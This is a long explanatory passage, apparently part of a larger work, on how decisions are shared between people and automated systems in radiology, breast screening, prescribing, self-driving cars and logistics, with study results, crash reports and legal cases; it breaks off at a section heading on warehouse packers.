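Even so, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by how reliably each gave higher probabilities to patients with a finding than to patients without it. A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so each set of predictions contained information the other lacked.

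Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% of the way toward the AI's, but on average brought them no closer to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when they gave a finding a very low probability, but hurt their performance when the probability was intermediate. Radiologists who were unsure did better with the predictions, while those already confident that a finding was absent did worse. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

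### Two errors in using a prediction

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how a radiologist combines the AI's evidence with her own:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Her own odds are the odds she would give without the AI, and the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply them. The weight she gives her own odds is b, and the weight she gives the AI's evidence is d. Both weights would be 1 if she used the odds and the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave their own odds a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26.

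Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an opacity, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 4. The right answer is even odds, or 50%. A weight of 0.26 shrinks the factor of 4 to about 1.4, so even if she gives her own evidence full weight, she reaches only 26%. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight is called automation neglect. It wastes good advice, but it can't explain why some radiologists got worse, because her estimate still moves in the right direction.

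The other error is to get the factor itself wrong. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is correlation neglect, like the estate agent counting one house sale twice, but it can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that is a reason for concern. But if the radiologist can see a shadow that would normally lead the AI to give 60%, the 30% is mildly reassuring, and she should lower her estimate.

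The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent and gave it full weight. They measured error as the difference between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 0% or 100%.

| Change in the radiologist's estimate | Share of assessments | Effect of seeing the AI's prediction on the average error |
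|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

Weighted by how often they occur, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, which is why the average barely moved.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so the data don't support the idea that fear of a lawsuit makes them willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, since paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

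### Why the best design rarely shows radiologists the prediction

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should handle each case. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at zero. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is typically half as bad as a missed finding.

For opacities, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed opacity costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, but they should read most of these without seeing the AI's prediction.

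When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI alone does even better and takes none of her time. When the AI is uncertain, she does better without its prediction. She should therefore see the prediction in only a few cases. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they should see it in many more, so training could change the result. For now, the result supports the separation of roles that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since proposed for hospitals.

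The image classifier dates from 2019, and although Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in 2023, the August 2026 version uses the same AI. A current classifier would probably be confident about more X-rays, so more of them would go to the AI alone. If it could also read the clinical history, the radiologists would lose an advantage they had in this study. It is less clear that a better AI would fix the two errors, although radiologists who used it every day might learn how much weight to give it.

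### The Swedish screening trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

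The software could also mark suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists read each mammogram first without the marks and then with them (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests. The same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read for, so the AI group didn't get a better team.

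*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
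| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

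The trial was designed to test whether AI would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It showed that AI did not, but it did not show that AI reduces them. The central estimate was 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The Lancet's press release, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), states that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

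Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Many may have become dangerous later, and finding those early would help, but others may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

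### Two roles in one trial

In the MASAI trial, the AI both sorted mammograms and marked them. The trial can't show which role produced the gain, because the AI group got both and the comparison group got neither. Separating the two effects would take four groups, as in the chest X-ray experiment. One group would get only the sorting, one only the marks, one both and one neither.

The saving in work must have come from the sorting, which removed most of the second readings. The extra cancers found are harder to explain, because removing second readings would by itself probably cause a few cancers to be missed. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. The marks may have more than made up for that loss.

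But the radiologists also saw the risk scores. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make them look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. They also told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The scores, this instruction or both could have contributed to the results.

Researchers can't compare mammograms with the same score across the two groups either, because the software never scored the comparison group's mammograms. If it scored them now, researchers could, for example, compare readings by one radiologist who saw the marks with readings by two who didn't, for mammograms scored 8 or 9.

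MASAI's results may be consistent with those of the chest X-ray experiment. That experiment compared radiologists' answers with and without the AI, whereas MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. AI could improve a programme by directing radiologists' attention to the right mammograms, even if they weighed its answer on each mammogram no better than the radiologists in the X-ray experiment did.

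The form of the advice may also matter, because a radiologist can inspect a spot that the software marks on an image but has nothing to inspect if it gives only a probability. A randomized colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, offers some support for this. Software that pointed out suspected growths during the examination raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

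In a trial of open-ended diagnosis described in the same review, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trials differ in many other ways, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

Practice could be another reason. The Swedish radiologists learned whether the women they recalled had cancer, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have taught them to trust the AI. The gain in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, but the estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance.

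Letting radiologists reject the AI's suggestions was clearly useful. Among the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 recalls to the 861 in the AI group, an increase of 35%. Radiologists also remained responsible for the final decision. Lång and colleagues say that leaving it to them was a practical way to meet legal requirements, since the law on AI that reads mammograms alone was uncertain.

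### When the AI gets worse

A reviewing clinician is also supposed to notice when the AI stops working properly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions* (November 2026), a study in npj Digital Medicine, tested this with 48 physicians. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers cut from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

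The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

If the AI was wrong every time in the final stage, the physicians must have overruled it whenever they answered correctly, which was in more than half of the cases. Yet most of them didn't report a problem. A doctor who works around bad advice without reporting it may protect her own patients, but the hospital doesn't learn that it should switch the system off.

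Having physicians form their own view before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the final stage, physicians who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. MASAI's radiologists also looked at each mammogram before turning on the marks, but this result gives reason to doubt that doing so would protect patients if the software failed.

The study tested only one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. In the final stage, the researchers mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so some of the fall may reflect confusing cases rather than bad advice. Still, a hospital that relies on individual doctors to report a failing AI would be taking a risk. Neely says the researchers favor monitoring by the organization, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

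### Diabetic eye screening

Some medical AI already decides without a clinician's approval. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that such systems could extend care to places with too few clinicians. He wants developers to test them with minimal clinical oversight, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. Testing with minimal oversight makes sense because a trial in which doctors correct the AI's mistakes reveals little about how the AI would perform without them.

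Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, was an early example. Software examines photographs of the eye and decides whether the patient should see a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both met the targets agreed with the FDA, and no specialist checked the system's readings at the point of care.

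Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At those rates, the software would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 healthy people. The specialist who examines the referred patients would catch the false alarms. Nobody would re-examine the 26 missed patients until their next screening, unless their sight got worse first or the clinic audited a sample of the photographs.

With no specialist reading the photographs, a patient whose disease the software missed would probably have to seek compensation from the clinic or the software company. How the two would share the cost depends on their contract and local law.

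### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 mammograms with low risk scores (1 to 7), or about one in 5,000. At 50 mammograms an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. A hospital short of radiologists might reasonably use those hours for other work.

But the radiologists could also recall a woman because she had reported a lump, which the software had no information about. A screening programme that cleared mammograms automatically would still need someone to follow up the symptoms women report.

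In *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported a Spanish trial that tested automatic clearing on 31,301 women. They applied two strategies to the same mammograms. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In the other, the AI cleared the low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists had to read only about a third of all the mammograms under the second strategy.

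The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's safety margin. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms, while detection and recall stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional scan.

The AI had two roles in this trial too, but this trial gives better evidence of which one produced the gain. Clearing a mammogram can only avoid a recall or miss a cancer, so apart from chance differences between readers, the extra cancers found and the extra recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support.

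During the trial, the radiologists using the standard strategy could catch any cancer in a mammogram that the AI had cleared. In routine use, they would not see that mammogram, and the cancer would be found only through symptoms, an audit or the next screening. The screening programme that chose the threshold would then have to explain the miss, though Lång and colleagues' warning about legal uncertainty fully applies here.

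A threshold that works in one place may also fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on past cases from the UK's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting. A badly set threshold wastes time or weakens a second check when a radiologist reads every mammogram, but it can leave cancers undetected when the AI clears mammograms alone, because no radiologist reads them.

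### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah has gone further and let AI prescribe. The state already allowed one company's system to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Renewing a prescription is easier in one respect than issuing the first one, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The main danger is that the patient's condition has changed since then.

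In October 2026 a pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do. Physicians review less of its work as the pilot goes on:

| Patients | Physician's role | When the physician can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Before it takes effect |
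| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Possibly after treatment has started |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Only if the prescription is in the sample |

In the first stage, a physician approves the prescription and shares responsibility for it. By the third stage, no physician sees most prescriptions, so the patient or pharmacist is most likely to notice a mistake. An injured patient would then probably seek compensation from the company, since no physician made or approved the decision.

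Reviewing 500 patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if the physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or six in every 1,000 patients, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams but not for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. The calculation also assumes that the physicians recognize every error they see, which the heart-sound study gives some reason to doubt.

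The weekly sample has to be large enough to catch errors. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the sample would include a wrong one in only about 18% of weeks. On average, the physician would take more than five weeks to find the first one.

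## In driving, can a person take back control in time?

A driver who has to take over from a car may have only a few seconds, while a physician reviewing a prescription can take as long as she needs. Whether a few seconds is enough depends partly on what the driver was doing beforehand, and therefore on what the car's designer expected her to do.

Carmakers and regulators usually describe this division with the six levels in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The easiest way to tell the levels apart is by who must watch the road and who must act when the system fails.

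| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | The driver, at once |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver, at once |
| 3 | Drives, in set conditions | The system | The person in the driver's seat, when the car asks |
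| 4 | Drives, in set conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The system | The system |

An automation level describes people's duties rather than the quality of the equipment. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* notes that a Level 2 feature does not become Level 3 when the driver looks away. At Level 3, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user" under the standard. This person may look away from the road and doesn't have to spot hazards the system misses, but must be able to take over on request.

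### How far a car travels during a handover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Takeover time is the time from the car's request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds for people who had been holding a device such as a phone.

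The table converts these times into distances at 60 km/h, the limit of BMW's Level 3 system, and at two higher speeds. The last row shows how far the car travels in seven seconds because, according to an earlier review, a fully distracted driver needs at least that much warning.

| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (average takeover) | 45 m | 76 m | 98 m |
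| 3.61 seconds (average takeover when holding a device) | 60 m | 100 m | 130 m |
| 7 seconds (shortest sufficient warning) | 117 m | 194 m | 253 m |

The car still has to stop after the driver starts to act. In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a car travelling at 100 km/h prompted the driver to take over seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 50 metres on a dry road, so a driver who only brakes has to start within about 5.2 seconds. The average driver would start two and a half seconds before that limit.

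However, a significant minority of drivers need much longer than average to take back control, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. In one experiment it cites, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver one standard deviation slower would take about 6.2 seconds, which is too long to stop in the Delft scenario.

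Those older drivers were in no immediate danger, and people react faster when they have to. Across the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers took an average of 3.95 seconds to take back control in the least urgent situations and 2.25 seconds in the most urgent. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor guide to how quickly they could have acted in an emergency.

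People also took over about a second faster the second time, and about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual warning. But only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, so simulator times may not carry over to the road.

More warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This could work well for a planned motorway exit. It is much harder when a sensor fails or a load falls off a lorry, because the car would have to detect the problem 361 metres in advance to give ten seconds' warning at 130 km/h.

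### When the driver supervises: the Tempe crash

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so the car may give no warning. Companies testing more advanced systems have also relied on a person to keep watch. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself while an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise.

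NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead but takes her for a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
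| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back emergency braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

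Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take over if the danger was real. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to soften it. The design therefore depended most on the operator when she had almost no time left to act.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. That was probably enough, but it can't have left much to spare, because people supervising Level 2 systems took 2.14 seconds on average in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected.

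Uber had removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a reconstruction by the British organization Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed a lot before hitting it. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

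Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer, much as Bainbridge had argued about industrial plants.

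Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although the company had designed the backup driver's job. The driver, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car and left Volvo's braking system on. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. Uber also began phasing out the delay before emergency braking.

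### What regulators found about Tesla Autopilot

Uber could choose, train and watch its operators, but a company that sells Level 2 cars to the public has much less control over who supervises them. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle in front while the driver supervises. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports its investigation of 956 crashes. Investigators excluded 489, for example because Autopilot wasn't in use, another vehicle was at fault or there was too little information.

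In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the Tesla hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the crash. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions. The other 111 left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and quick reactions are little help to drivers who don't know they have taken back control.

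At least 13 of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive, while the system's abilities encouraged them to trust it. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings, and NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more in which federal records listed Autopilot or Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving system as engaged.

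Neither set of figures can show whether people crash more often with these systems than without them. That would require the number of miles driven with and without the systems on comparable roads. NHTSA's findings are better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails.

### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

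In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School (2025) reports. Tesla has to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

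Tesla's appeal has drawn several outside briefs. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla so heavily has no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which also opposes the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

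Whether a maker should share responsibility at all is a separate question from how large the award should be. A driver who reaches for a phone is plainly at fault. But if a company can foresee that its system will tempt drivers to do so, it can also take steps against it, such as monitoring their attention more closely or limiting where the system works. A jury that assigned all the blame to the driver would have given the company less reason to take those steps.

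### When the car calls the driver back

Level 3 suits human attention better, because it doesn't ask people to watch a road they have little reason to watch. Mercedes introduced its system, Drive Pilot, in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW's system cost €6,000 and let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. Mercedes later raised its system's speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h.

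These limits make the handover safer. At 60 km/h, a car whose driver doesn't respond can stop in under 20 metres if it brakes hard, and the traffic around it is probably slow too. But the limits also confine the system to traffic jams and other slow motorway driving, where many buyers would not get €6,000 worth of use from it.

BMW decided to drop its Level 3 system from the 7 Series when it updated the car in 2026, after Mercedes made a similar decision about the S-Class, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis had shelved its own system in 2025, before putting it on sale. S&P Global (2026) attributes the systems' poor reception partly to their limited usefulness and frequent deactivation. BMW and Mercedes were the only companies offering Level 3 in Germany, so buyers of new cars there no longer seem to have that option.

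When the car does the driving, its maker also takes on part of the responsibility, so it has to test many more rare situations and faces more legal risk, as 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains. BMW and Mercedes are now concentrating on advanced Level 2 systems, which can work on more roads while the driver remains responsible for watching. That makes commercial sense, but it gives drivers back the job of watching the road, which people did very badly in Tempe.

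BMW is still developing Level 3 despite weak demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Mercedes is also working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), WardsAuto reports. In an average takeover at that speed, the car travels 98 metres before the driver does anything, so it would have to handle most emergencies itself, which would make it close to Level 4.

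### When nobody in the car is responsible

At Level 4 the car must reach safety without help from its passengers. In some cars a handover is impossible, as in Tesla's Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab began commercial service in Austin in September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announces an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

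Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, still uses people to help its cars remotely. When a car's software can't determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to staff who see what the car's cameras see. They can answer or suggest a route. Waymo says that the car remains in control and doesn't rely solely on their answers. The roles are usually reversed in medicine, where software advises the doctor, who makes the decision.

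A delayed answer is less dangerous than a delayed takeover at motorway speed, because the car can slow down or stop while it waits, but it can still hold up traffic. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

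A small shortage of staff can quickly produce long delays. Suppose 20 people can together answer 40 requests a minute, and the cars normally send 30. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer.

The same problem can affect any system that passes its uncertain cases to people. A firm might have enough clerks for the 150 invoices its software defers in a normal month, but not for a month when a big supplier changes its invoice format and the software defers all of that supplier's invoices at once. Hiring enough staff for the worst day is expensive. Waymo instead said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This shortens the queue by letting the cars decide more cases themselves, so it is safe only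 if the staff were mostly confirming what the cars would have done anyway.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis described in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers count every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles driven. They compare this rate with one for human drivers in the same cities, based on police reports and adjusted upward because people don't report every crash.

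The difference is too large to be explained by small errors in that adjustment, but Waymo did the analysis itself. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is 82% safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new one. Nor can the comparison settle whether Waymo's cars have fewer deaths than human drivers, who would be expected to have only about three over this distance at the American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. And because remote staff helped the cars, the record reflects their work as well as the software's.

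A system that performs well on average can still fail in strange ways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. As of 18 November, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

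Most human drivers would understand what a line of police cars means. If a driverless car doesn't, remote staff can correct the mistake only if the car requests help or someone else raises the alarm, and the car won't request help if its software hasn't detected a problem. However, once Waymo has a remedy for a fault, it can apply it across its whole fleet. By the end of November, it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

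Outside investigators provide another check. The NTSB is investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened its own evaluation in January 2026. Because the car had no driver to question, both agencies have to concentrate on the system and the company that runs it.

### How British law divides responsibility

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. It applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act distinguishes three roles:

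| Role | Who fills it | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the carmaker or software developer | How the vehicle behaves when it is driving itself |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control | Taking over when the vehicle asks; other duties such as insurance and roadworthiness |
| Licensed operator | The company running journeys with no user-in-charge | Overseeing the journeys and responding to problems such as breakdowns |

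While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorised company answers to the regulator, which can fine it or restrict or withdraw the authorisation. When the car needs the person to take over, it issues a transition demand and must allow enough time to respond. The person's immunity ends when that time runs out, so a user-in-charge who has fallen asleep may be breaking the law. The car must still be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond.

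The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both were supposed to be monitoring the car. It does address one cause of misplaced trust by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. People injured by a self-driving car don't have to wait for the companies to settle who was at fault. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

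The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested it yet. The hardest cases may involve people who respond in time but take control just before an almost unavoidable crash. A court would then have to decide what a careful and competent driver could have done in the remaining second or two.

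## In logistics, should people be able to overrule the system?

A warehouse manager who disagrees with the software usually has more than a second or two to respond, and a bad decision is more likely to lose money than to kill someone. Retailers and warehouses also make thousands of similar decisions and record the results. This makes them good places to study what happens when people override a machine.

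Software does much of the planning in modern supply chains. It forecasts demand, orders stock, assigns work and plans delivery routes. Robots move many of the goods, as Hercules robots do at the Amazon warehouse in Kent, Washington, described in Stroh's *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (2026). People pick awkward items, handle exceptions such as damaged goods, and can often change the software's decisions. At Shanghai's Yangshan port, one system dispatches 29 quay cranes, 121 yard cranes and 155 driverless vehicles, while operators can work the cranes from a control room more than 30 kilometres away, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026).

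### Merchants who overrule a stocking tool

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested overrides at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool made decisions about the retailer's products, and merchants could overrule it in case they had information it lacked. On average, their overrides made the decisions significantly less profitable.

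However, the result depended on how long the product had been selling. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones, probably because a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from. A merchant may realize that a popular car model is now old enough to need new brake pads before this shows up in the sales figures. With a mature product, the figures probably contain most of what she knows.

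*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study at another large retailer, also reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little past data or when conditions were very uncertain. But they could make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

The car-parts retailer could therefore split the work by case, letting merchants overrule the tool only on growing products. But the retailer would have to know a product's stage at the time of the decision, and the point when sales stopped growing is much easier to see in hindsight.

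### Packers who choose a different box

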